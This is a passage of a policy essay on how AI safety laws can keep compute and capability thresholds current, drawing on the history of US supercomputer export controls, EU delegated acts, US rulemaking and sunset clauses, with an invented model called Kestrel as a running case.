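*Computer Export Controls* (Baumgartner, 2005) recounts that computer companies asked Congress to cut the wait to 30 days and accepted 60 as a compromise. Congress cut it to 60 in October 2000, too late for the August report. A co-author of the 1997 provision defended the wait, telling a U.S. House committee that it had not stopped exports and simply gave the government a chance to review certain sales.

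In 1999, officials made the changes more predictable by promising to review the levels every six months. They also announced that the next level for tier 2, a group of less sensitive countries, would probably be between 32,000 and 36,000 MTOPS (Federal Register, 1999). The government then chose 33,000. Erben and colleagues want AI regulators to publish similar expected ranges.

#### What the auditors found

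Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), reviewed these decisions repeatedly. It found that the government had changed the number many times without establishing what the number was supposed to prevent.

The 1996 increase relied on a Stanford University study. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the study lacked evidence for its claim that nobody could control the spread of such computers, and did not assess what countries of concern might do with them.

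GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective. A buyer could connect many small, unlicensed computers into a cluster, and people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, when the threshold for a single machine was 28,000. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

GAO also found that officials had set the 28,000 MTOPS threshold slightly above the 26,000 MTOPS rating of an eight-processor computer that industry expected to be widely available by early 2001. They had not started from a judgement about danger. The law required the President's report to cover all potential military uses, but the report mentioned only 22 of the 172 uses that a government-sponsored study had identified up to that level.

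The next large increase relied on a wrong forecast and moved the threshold ahead of the technology. Officials chose 190,000 MTOPS because industry told them that ten companies would soon be selling servers of about that power. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten was making such a server by May 2002. Commerce had not commissioned its own market study because, its officials said, industry had already made its case informally.

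In 2001, an Energy Department body concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. By then, the government was allowing sales of computers many times as powerful without a licence. The market had made those machines harder to control but no less useful to a weapons laboratory.

Changing the unit of measurement took far longer than changing the number. A study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor benchmark. By 2000, government experts and industry agreed that it was outdated, partly because it relied heavily on a processor's clock speed. Commerce told GAO in 2002 that replacing it would require a change in the law. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with weighted teraflops.

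The argument over where to set the threshold continued under the new unit. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO could not determine why officials had chosen 0.75 weighted teraflops over the alternatives. At that level, 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed under extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence. The Defense Department replied that nobody could list every military use when the technology changed so quickly, and that many exported machines would soon be obsolete. GAO answered that a computer the US government no longer finds useful may still be useful to others.

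The comparison with AI is imperfect because an export licence could stop a sale, while most AI thresholds so far lead to tests, reports and safeguards, so an unnecessary duty usually does less harm. But a cluster is a good analogy for several ways around a compute threshold. The export rule measured single machines, and buyers combined many of them to get the power they wanted. An AI developer can similarly combine Heron with other software, or let it work longer on each task, without adding to its training compute.

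The history also suggests that regulators should worry more about which measure they choose than about the first number they set. American officials could raise the number in a few months, but they took more than ten years to replace a measure that their own experts had rejected.

### The argument over acting on incomplete evidence

If evidence about AI becomes outdated so quickly, a government might prefer to wait until it has better evidence. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which Bengio chaired, calls the resulting problem the *evidence dilemma*. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

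1. AI abilities can improve faster than researchers can establish what harm they cause.
2. A rule that rests on thin evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary.
3. A government that waits for strong evidence may act too late to prevent serious harm.
4. A government must therefore risk one of these errors.

The first premise is well supported. METR's time-horizon estimates double every few months, while researchers studying real-world harm have to wait for people to use a model and for some of them to misuse it, and then have to discover the misuse.

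The export controls support the second. The increase to 190,000 MTOPS was based on an unchecked and incorrect claim about the following year's servers.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the kind of harm. If a model gives bad tax advice, a regulator can wait for complaints and order a correction. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, nobody can recall the copies. Waiting is also more dangerous if abilities arrive suddenly, because the evidence may then come at almost the same time as the harm.

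Rishi Bommasani and colleagues are probably the best-known advocates of basing AI policy on evidence. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), they argue that lawmakers should start from a scientific understanding of AI's risks, particularly marginal risk. Marginal risk is how much a model adds to what people could already do with a search engine or older software. On this view, a rule against Heron needs evidence that thieves do better with Heron than with the tools they already have. But the group does not recommend waiting passively for evidence. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and other co-authors wrote that policy should also speed up the production of evidence.

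Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof can lead governments to neglect some risks systematically. Researchers find it easier to study harms that have happened before and that they can measure. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. Casper and his colleagues also note that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose 15 regulatory goals that would help governments find and study risks, and argue that governments should pursue these first.

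The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest, since both want laws that make companies disclose more and make independent research easier. They differ mainly over what a lack of evidence means. If researchers have looked hard for a danger and found little, a government has some reason to hold back, but it can learn almost nothing from a lack of evidence when researchers couldn't look.

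The second situation is common in AI, as weak elicitation and Anthropic's redactions of METR's report show. This supports duties to test and disclose, but it doesn't by itself justify a ban at any particular level of capability. The tobacco comparison also has limits, because a company can demand more evidence in bad faith and still be right that a proposed rule wouldn't work.

Another difficulty with waiting is that much of the evidence about AI goes out of date, so it doesn't simply accumulate until a government knows enough to act. A careful two-year study of how criminals used the models of 2024 would be excellent evidence about those models, but much weaker evidence about the models on sale when it came out. A government that always waits for studies of that quality could remain permanently behind.

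### If-then commitments

One way to address this problem is to decide now what to do if certain evidence appears later. Holden Karnofsky describes this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Under this approach, if a model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays deployment, or if necessary development, until they are.

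In one of Karnofsky's examples, a developer whose model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction would have to make sure that users could not easily get such help from it. People can agree to this commitment without first agreeing on when such models will arrive. Someone who thinks they are decades away gives up little by accepting it, because they don't expect it to apply until then, and someone who expects them next year gets a safeguard in time.

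The idea addresses premise 4 of the evidence dilemma because a government can pass the rule early and have its expensive requirements take effect only if the evidence emerges. The safety frameworks companies publish largely take this form, as does the invented law in Heron's case.

An if-then rule should also age better than a compute threshold. However much algorithms improved, a rule for models that "can carry out a complete attack on a typical small company's network" would still cover Wren, which had a tiny training run, and not Plover, which had a large one.

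But the approach requires someone to be able to tell when a model has the capability, and no test for biological weapons can yet support a duty. The wording can also become outdated, as Anthropic found with "significant help" in its upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A typical small company may also be much harder to rob in 2028 than in 2026, and the rule would then cover models that pose little danger.

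The "then" part of an if-then commitment can also fail, because a developer may reach the capability before anyone has invented an adequate safeguard. In that case, the commitment requires the developer to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping. If the commitment is voluntary, the company can rewrite it instead. A statute would be harder to rewrite, although a legislature can also come under pressure to change it.

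An if-then rule also works badly if a model goes from harmless to dangerous between two assessments, because the rule can't respond until a test detects the change. Karnofsky's scheme therefore sets the trigger at warning signs that appear before the danger itself. But an early trigger brings back some of the overinclusion that if-then rules were meant to avoid. That seems acceptable when the safeguard is better security, but harder to justify when it is a halt to development.

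### Is a dated rule worse than none?

Whether a dated rule is still worth having depends largely on what it requires. Suppose that covering every dangerous model would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year. The rule's yearly benefit is then $500 million multiplied by the share of dangerous models it covers, and its cost is the number of models it covers multiplied by the cost per model. As the rule ages, its benefit falls because it covers a smaller share of the dangerous models, and its cost rises because it covers more models overall.

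In this invented case, a new threshold covers five models, including 90% of the dangerous ones. A few years later, it covers 200 models but only 40% of the dangerous ones.

| Duty | Cost per model | Net yearly value, new threshold | Net yearly value, aged threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and reporting | $0.5 million | $447.5 million | $100 million |
| Delayed or restricted release | $20 million | $350 million | –$3.8 billion |

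The outdated threshold has lost most of its value for testing and reporting, but it is still better than no rule. For restrictions on release, it is now much worse than no rule. The figures are only illustrative, and the second result would change if the possible harm were larger. They do show why a legislature can tolerate an old number in a disclosure law but should hesitate to use it to decide who may release a model.

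However old a fixed compute threshold gets, it still covers the largest training runs, an advantage that critics of its age tend to overlook. The EU's 2023 threshold applies to any model bigger than GPT-4, and the reports it requires would help officials choose a better one. Even the "ineffective" export controls probably did some good. GAO noted in 2002 that some countries of concern had trouble building clusters and that clusters were harder to run than a finished machine, so the higher threshold would let these countries buy what they had struggled to make.

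The calculation leaves out the harm an old rule can do beyond its direct costs. Customers and officials may assume that a model below the threshold is safe, as Livermore's analysts feared with clusters. A regulator with 200 files to read may also spend less time on the three important ones.

An old rule can also be hard to remove. In January 2001, President Clinton said he supported ending the computer export controls because no meaningful standard existed, but he kept them because the law required it. Two years later, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the provisions. A dated threshold does the most damage when it stays in place of a better rule, because lawmakers with no rule at all would have an obvious reason to write one.

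## How can a rule be updated without passing a new law?

Legislators can leave part of a rule open when they pass it. They may let officials change a number, define a term by something that changes without further legislation, keep the details out of the statute, or set a date for the law to expire. Laws and bills on AI use all of these methods, which differ greatly in what they can correct.

Suppose a small company releases a model called Kestrel on 1 March 2027. A new training method let the company build it for $12 million with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's compute threshold and far below the American ones. Yet Kestrel performs as well as models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, both on general benchmarks and against the forty test networks. The company publishes the method, so other developers will soon have similar models.

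### Delegated acts and alerts in the EU

A *delegated act* is a measure by which the European Commission changes non-essential parts of a law under a power given in that law. The AI Act gives the Commission such a power over the 10^25 threshold. It may amend the number and add benchmarks and indicators when technology changes, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient, as *Legal Considerations* explains. Article 97 of the Act sets out the procedure:

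1. The Commission drafts the change, consults experts from the member states and normally publishes the draft for four weeks of comment.
2. It adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.
3. Either body can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority.
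4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. The two bodies can shorten the wait by both telling the Commission that they will not object.

The comment and objection periods normally take about four months, or seven with an extension, not counting drafting. Parliament and the Council can reject the act but not amend it. Either can revoke the Commission's power altogether.

The Commission does not appear to have used this power to change the threshold, and the governments that lobbied it wanted a higher number, which would leave Kestrel even further outside. Lowering the number would also be a problem, because Kestrel's method cuts the necessary computation by a factor of at least 12.5. If it saves as much at every scale, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to keep covering models with the abilities that once took 10^25 FLOP. The threshold would then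 also cover many weak models whose developers had used the old method.

A *qualified alert* is quicker because it concerns one model. Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. The Commission then informs the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, and can demand documents or test the model before deciding whether to designate it. The Board cannot veto a designation, but the developer can challenge it in court.

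The Act sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. If evaluators published Kestrel's results in April 2027, the panel could send an alert within weeks and the Commission could designate the model by summer. This timeline is only a guess, since there is no known precedent.

Critics of delegated updating worry about capture, where the companies under a rule, or governments that want to protect them, end up shaping it. France's interest in a threshold that would exempt Mistral shows that the worry is reasonable. Defenders can answer that the Commission has to publish its draft and that Parliament can reject a bad one. But Parliament's veto doesn't help when the Commission leaves an old threshold in place, as it has so far. An alert helps a little more here, because officials would have to decide to ignore a reasoned case from independent experts.

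### Numbers that an agency sets

American agencies usually change a number in a rule through *rulemaking*, the procedure for making or changing binding rules under a power given by statute. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final rule, which companies can challenge in court.

California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made the state's Government Operations Agency responsible for setting the bill's compute threshold from 1 January 2027. Until then, the final text covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. If the agency missed the date, the old compute figure would have stayed in force until it acted.

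The agency could not have changed the $100 million figure, however, because it was in the statute. *Legal Considerations* points out that a model had to meet both tests to be covered, and that the cost test would exempt more and more models as computing became cheaper. This was useful protection against overinclusion, but Kestrel cost only $12 million, so it would have been exempt even if the agency had lowered the compute figure the week after its release.

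The U.S. House of Representatives' original *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill, would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish each decision with its reasons. An increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule.

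The bill's criteria fit badly with this one-way power. The Under Secretary would have to choose the level that best covers models presenting catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, considering "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Kestrel's training method is such an advance, and it is a reason to lower that level.

Legislators might understandably want a power that can only loosen the law. As chips get cheaper and training runs grow, a fixed threshold comes to cover ordinary models, just as the limit on supercomputer exports came to cover Apple's desktop. Companies can also plan more easily if they know that no official will suddenly bring them under the law. The 180-day wait is as long as the one Congress imposed on computer exporters in 1997. Like that wait, it would mostly postpone relief for companies, since the Under Secretary could not use the power to bring more companies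 under the law.

The bill gives officials more freedom over what covered companies must do. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, then review them every year. The same initial deadline applies to rules for licensing independent auditors and criteria for deciding when a developer has substantially modified a model. A better test for cyberattacks could therefore become part of every large developer's framework without a vote in Congress. The test would not apply to Kestrel, because the frameworks cover only models above the threshold.

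#### The argument over giving officials this power

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes the bill's rulemaking authority as "narrow". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls it very strong, in comments that thezvi reproduces. He was comparing the bill with a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. He found almost no rulemaking power in Anthropic's draft.

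Bullock saw a possible reason for the difference. Someone who takes safety seriously but distrusts the executive branch might still want to limit such powers, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom thezvi also quotes, concluded that Anthropic was terrified of an executive that could stop it at will. Anthropic has since said that it will revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

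The fear that officials will single out one company is more convincing for emergency orders against a single model than for rulemaking. An official who wanted to hurt one company by changing a threshold would have to propose the change in public, answer comments, apply it to that company's rivals as well and defend it in court. Minimum requirements for frameworks are easier to abuse than thresholds, since officials could write them to target one company's known weakness.

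According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, the White House's policy framework of early 2026 told Congress not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". The FRONTIER Act would put the rulemaking inside the existing Commerce Department. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the resulting office would be underpowered.

Slow rulemaking may be the bigger problem. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, and left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026), the agency published a proposed rule in April 2024 and then missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final one. Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that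 CISA has now sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites this history as a warning, because four years after the law passed, companies still had no settled definition of the incidents they must report.

By that standard, 180 days for the FRONTIER Act's first rules looks very optimistic. The comparison is a little unfair, since the cyber rule covers companies in 16 sectors, while a rule for frontier developers would cover perhaps a dozen companies. Changing a number in an existing rule should also be quicker than writing the first version. Once American officials had decided to raise the supercomputer threshold, they did so in a few months.

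Other bills would leave more to officials. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would have the Commerce Department write regulations for covered models with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The draft SAFE AI Act would require models to meet safety standards that the government sets. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would have no binding federal safety standards.

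The revision might still remove the one-way limit. By late November, Trahan had released only a summary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Reviews on a fixed schedule

S.B. 53 gives no official the power to change its definitions. Instead, California's Department of Technology must review them every year and send recommendations to the Legislature, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department considers new evidence, technical developments and thresholds in other laws, and consults companies, academics, government and open-source developers. It can recommend changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

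The recommendations bind nobody. The Legislature can adopt them, alter them or never discuss them, and the governor can veto any bill that results.

Kestrel comes out two months after the first report is due, so the department may not address it until the second, due by 1 January 2028. If legislators then introduced a bill immediately and it moved as fast as S.B. 53 did, the new definition would apply from January 2029, 22 months after Kestrel went on sale. Legislators could cut about three months from that delay by making the bill an urgency measure, which takes effect at once but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

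That assumes they read the report. The export controls give little reason for confidence, since MTOPS stayed in use for eleven years after an official study called it a poor measure. A nonbinding review is easiest to neglect when the subject is technical and no company is asking for a change. In Kestrel's case, most companies that noticed the gap would be benefiting from it.

Supporters can say that the review costs almost nothing and leaves the decision with elected legislators. It also gives any legislator who wants to act a ready-made text and a public record of the reasons for it, which could shorten drafting by months. The review may be enough for a disclosure law, where an outdated threshold does limited harm.

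A legislature could make a review harder to neglect by letting the department's number take effect after, say, 90 days unless the Legislature voted against it, much as an EU delegated act does. Constitutional limits on delegation would affect how a state could write this. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the problem of neglected reviews, since the Under Secretary who finds a threshold out of date could also change it, though only upwards.

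### Definitions that move by themselves

The version of S.B. 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 did not need an official to update it. It covered any model that used more than 10^26 operations, and any model that used enough computation that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" as a model that used more than that in 2024. Developers would have used common benchmarks to make the comparison.

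This definition would have covered Kestrel on the day of its release, and possibly earlier. If small trial runs had shown the company how well the new method worked, it could reasonably have expected the result before starting the full run. Nobody would have had to notice Kestrel, propose a change or wait for a veto period to end. If the company disagreed, a court would have made the final decision.

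But the model used for comparison may not have existed. No model had reached 10^26 when California's legislators chose that figure, and the first models Epoch AI lists with an estimate above it came out in 2025. A developer would have had to estimate how a larger 2024 model would have performed, and two honest developers could have reached different answers.

The definition was also fixed at the abilities of 2024's best models. As methods improved, smaller training runs would have reached that level, so the law would have covered more models every year. By 2027 it might have applied to Plover, the customer service model, as well as Kestrel. That would be right if models with those general abilities remained dangerous permanently, but it would be a poor way to identify the most advanced models. The EU's description avoids this problem by referring to the most advanced models of the day, though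 it may stop covering a model that is still as dangerous as before.

Legislators replaced the performance test with the $100 million cost test after opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation. *Legal Considerations* notes that this reversed the protection. The performance test in the May text was there to cover strong models that used little computation, while the cost test in the final text was there to exclude cheap models that used a lot.

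#### An index that only loosens

The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if they were trained with 10^26 operations or more. It exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning was that an export licence achieves little if a foreign buyer can get a better model for free. The exemption would widen as open-weight models improved, without an amendment to the rule.

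Suppose exporters measured a model's power by how many of the forty test networks it beats, and the best open-weight model beats 15. A closed model that beats 18 needs a licence. If a developer anywhere in the world then publishes an open-weight model that beats 20, the closed model no longer needs a licence from that day, without any decision by an American official.

The index could therefore remove controls quickly, but it could not add any. Kestrel would have needed no licence, however strong it was, because it used too little computation. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so the index was never tested in practice.

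Developers could game both of these definitions. Under the May 2024 text, a developer could avoid the law by choosing benchmarks on which its model did badly, or by training the model to do badly. Under the Diffusion rule, a company that published one strong model would have freed every weaker closed model from control, including its own.

The first trick conflicts with the company's own marketing. A developer that advertises Kestrel as the equal of the leading models would have trouble convincing a court that it expected something weaker. Companies selling to the public nearly always want their benchmark scores to look high, which makes this index harder to game than it first appears. The index would be less reliable for a model that a company kept for its own use. The second trick is expensive because the company gives away its own work, and if the published model is stronger, the control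 has lost most of its purpose anyway. The comparison could still mislead if the open model were better at general tasks but worse at, say, attacking networks.

### Broad duties with the details elsewhere

A legislature can also write a duty so general that it does not need updating, and leave the details to documents that are easier to change. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for frontier AI. It proposes starting mainly with high-level principles, such as a duty to develop safe and secure systems, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. The rules should probably become more specific later, as people learn which safety practices work.

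The EU has taken roughly this approach. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with tools that reflect the state of the art, and to assess and mitigate the risks. The Code of Practice supplies the detail, and neither Parliament nor the Council has to vote on it or its revisions. The Commission's AI Office organises the drafting and then assesses, together with the AI Board, whether the Code is adequate. The Office can also encourage revisions as technology and standards develop.

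This is still not fast. Drafting the first Code started at the end of September 2024 and took just over nine months, missing the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. Formal technical standards have been slower, and their absence helped delay the duties on high-risk systems.

Companies have a partial veto because they can refuse to sign. Meta declined to sign the first Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both remain bound by the Act but must show compliance in some other way. The drafters know that a revision that required much more of developers could lose further signatures.

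The Code can improve what covered developers do, but it cannot extend coverage to new developers. Kestrel's developer would have no duties under the safety chapter until the model was classed as a systemic risk, probably through a designation. After that, nothing would need revising if the new training method made the usual tests unreliable, because the duty to use state-of-the-art evaluation would already require the developer to look for better ones.

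A legislature could go further and impose a general duty on every developer, whatever the size of the training run. That duty would cover Kestrel from the first day, but its developer might not know what the duty required until a regulator or court said so. Schuett and colleagues accept that principles give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce, while specific rules become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. One of the seven assumptions behind their advice is that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. This is plausible for a company with dozens of lawyers but much less so for the small company behind Kestrel, so a broad duty would work better for small firms if it came with a short code they could follow.

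Outside experts could also do some of the updating. The original FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verification organisation. The organisation would judge whether the developer's measures keep catastrophic risk acceptable, which the bill defines as outweighed by the model's expected benefits. To get a licence, the organisation would have to explain how its tests will keep up with technical change, and it would lose the licence if its methods became obsolete.

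This could bring new tests into use within months, but the companies would pay their own auditors. Bullock criticised Anthropic's draft for its lack of licensing, because he expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Licensing reduces that danger as long as the government is willing to take licences away.

### Laws that expire

The transparency and audit requirements in the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would lapse three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the draft's ban on state laws aimed at AI model development would lapse on the same terms. If Congress did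 nothing, the federal requirements would end and states would regain the power to regulate model development.

A rule with an expiry date comes up for renewal without anyone having to start the process. Renewal requires an ordinary act of Congress, however, so a majority in either chamber can block it, and so can a committee chair who never schedules it. Strictly speaking, then, an expiry date does not avoid the need for a new law, because the rule lapses if Congress does not pass one.

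If Congress had enacted the draft in January 2027, the first forced decision would come in January 2030, almost three years after Kestrel's release. The new law would then cover Kestrel only if Congress also rewrote the definition. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Utah legislator Doug Fiefia's complaint about a three-year limit on state AI laws: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." His point applies equally to the federal duties.

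A good law can also lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits. Congress let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expire at the end of September 2025, during a fight over the federal budget, and revived it only in November. Companies that oppose a law can demand concessions when it comes up for renewal, and a hurried Congress may extend the law without updating it.

The case for expiry dates is strongest for rules like the old computer export controls, which the House narrowly declined to repeal in 2003. With an expiry date, supporters of the controls would have needed to win a vote to keep them.

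Letting only the compute threshold expire would be safer than letting the whole law expire. The threshold might lapse after two years unless the legislature confirmed it, and the figure in the latest official review would then replace it. The duties to test and report would stay in force. None of the AI laws or bills discussed here does this, although it could be combined fairly easily with California's existing annual review.

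### How soon each would reach Kestrel

For the dates below, we assume that evaluators publish Kestrel's results in April 2027 and that any legal text not in force had become law as written.

| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 | Who has to act | Earliest date that Kestrel is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act lowering the EU threshold | Power in force, apparently unused | Commission, with no objection from Parliament or Council | About autumn 2027 |
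| Qualified alert and designation | Power in force, no known designation | Scientific panel, then Commission | Perhaps summer 2027 |
| Agency-set number, final S.B. 1047 | Vetoed | Government Operations Agency | Never, because Kestrel cost too little |
| Agency-set number, original FRONTIER Act | Pending bill, under revision | Under Secretary of Commerce | Never, because the number can only rise |
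| Annual review, S.B. 53 | In force, first report due by 1 January 2027 | Department of Technology, then Legislature and governor | About January 2029 |
| Performance test, May 2024 S.B. 1047 | Removed before the final vote | The developer | 1 March 2027 or earlier |
| Open-weight index, AI Diffusion rule | Rescinded | Nobody | Never, because Kestrel used too little compute |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | AI Office and developers | Only after Kestrel enters the systemic-risk class |
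| Three-year expiry, Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Congress | About 2030, if Congress also changes the definition |

The two fastest mechanisms, the performance test and the qualified alert, are based on Kestrel's abilities. The mechanisms that never work can only adjust a numerical threshold or exempt a model, and most American legislators have so far chosen numerical thresholds.

Designation works well for one surprising model but badly for a whole generation of models. Once thirty companies have adopted Kestrel's method, the Commission would need thirty decisions, each with its own evidence and its own possible court case. It would then need to change the general rule as well. The Commission could sensibly designate the first few models, learn from their assessments which abilities the method produces, and then use that evidence for a delegated act that adds a benchmark to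 the compute threshold.

All of this depends on someone finding out what Kestrel can do. An outside laboratory might test it because of its high public scores, but a developer whose model is below every compute threshold may have no duty to test for dangerous capabilities or to report the results. The AI Act's duty to notify the Commission arguably covers Kestrel already, but the Commission's guidance describes that duty only for models above the threshold. Officials could correct this by revising the guidance, without a delegated act or an objection period, though the revised guidance would not bind a court.

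## What legal limits slow the updating of rules?

To keep an AI law current, a legislature might simply require developers to add safeguards to any model that a panel of experts considers dangerous. The panel could then bring Kestrel under the law within days of seeing its results. Such a law would be open to challenge in both the United States and the EU, because elected legislators have to make the main policy choices and courts want an accountable official to make the remaining decisions.

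### How long an American rule takes

Suppose Congress has let the Commerce Department decide which models count as frontier models, and officials want to cover Kestrel. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires them to go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which they publish a proposed rule and the public comments on it. An economically significant rule also goes to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which weighs its costs and benefits and consults other departments. *Legal Considerations* gives the time these steps usually take.

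| Step | Usual time | Ways to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and comment, up to the final rule | Several months to several years | Congress can limit the step or set a deadline; the agency can skip it for "good cause" |
| White House review | Several months | Congress or OIRA can waive it |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | 30 to 60 days | The agency can waive it for "good cause" |

OIRA usually reviews both the proposal and the final rule, so these steps partly overlap. If Commerce needed two months to clear its proposal, seven more to reach a final rule and two more before the rule took effect, the rule would cover Kestrel 11 months after officials finished drafting the proposal. At METR's latest doubling time, time horizons would grow about eightfold in those 11 months.

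An agency has good cause to skip a rulemaking step if following it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". In October 2023, the US Commerce Department waived the normal 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia told investors that the restrictions on its most powerful data-centre chips took effect immediately, about three weeks early.

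Export controls are a weak precedent for a domestic safety rule, because Congress has exempted them from most of the ordinary rulemaking procedure. A court might find good cause to skip public comment if evaluators discovered that criminals were already using Kestrel against hospitals. It would probably reject the general argument that AI moves quickly, because that argument would excuse every AI rule from public comment.

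### When judges stop deferring

For forty years, when a federal statute was ambiguous, judges had to accept the responsible agency's reading if it was reasonable. This rule was called *Chevron deference*, after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

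A dispute over electric motors shows the difference. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for certain "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department issued standards for motors from a quarter of a horsepower to three horsepower. The manufacturers' trade association sued, arguing that a motor above one horsepower was not small. According to the opinion in *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy*, on FindLaw, officials had checked the manufacturers' own catalogues, which advertised general-purpose motors of up to three horsepower in the frame sizes the statute covered. In 2011 the court ruled for the department, finding the definition ambiguous and the department's reading permissible.

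Today a court would compare the two readings and choose the better one. The department might still win, since the catalogues are good evidence of how the industry used the term, but a reasonable reading would no longer be enough.

Suppose a federal law covers any model with performance "similar" to that of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, much as the May 2024 text of S.B. 1047 did. Commerce then decides that 8 × 10^24 operations are enough to reach that performance, so the law would cover Kestrel. If the law does not say who determines that figure, Kestrel's developer can ask a judge to read "similar" more narrowly, and the judge need not defer to Commerce.

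*Loper Bright* is a particular problem for an agency that updates its rules by reinterpreting the same statutory language. According to the opinion, a judge may find an agency's interpretation especially useful if the agency adopted it when the law was new and has kept it since. An agency loses that advantage if it changes its interpretation whenever a better AI model appears.

The Supreme Court noted that the Administrative Procedure Act still requires courts to review an agency's fact-finding and policymaking deferentially. A finding about how many of the forty test networks Kestrel beats would therefore be fairly safe from challenge, but the conclusion that this makes Kestrel a "frontier model" would be easier to contest.

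Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the decision gives scientific questions to judges instead of the agency experts better able to answer them. She wrote that few judges would feel confident deciding when an alpha amino acid polymer counts as a protein, while the Food and Drug Administration probably has scores of scientists who could. The majority answered that judges can learn from an agency's expertise without being bound by its view.

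The majority opinion accepts that Congress may expressly tell an agency to define a term, and it gives examples of statutes that do so. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) therefore overstates the decision when it tells policymakers that they can no longer leave definitions to agencies.

### How much Congress can hand over

Under the *nondelegation doctrine*, Congress may not give away its legislative power. It must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This test has been lenient, and the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both in 1935.

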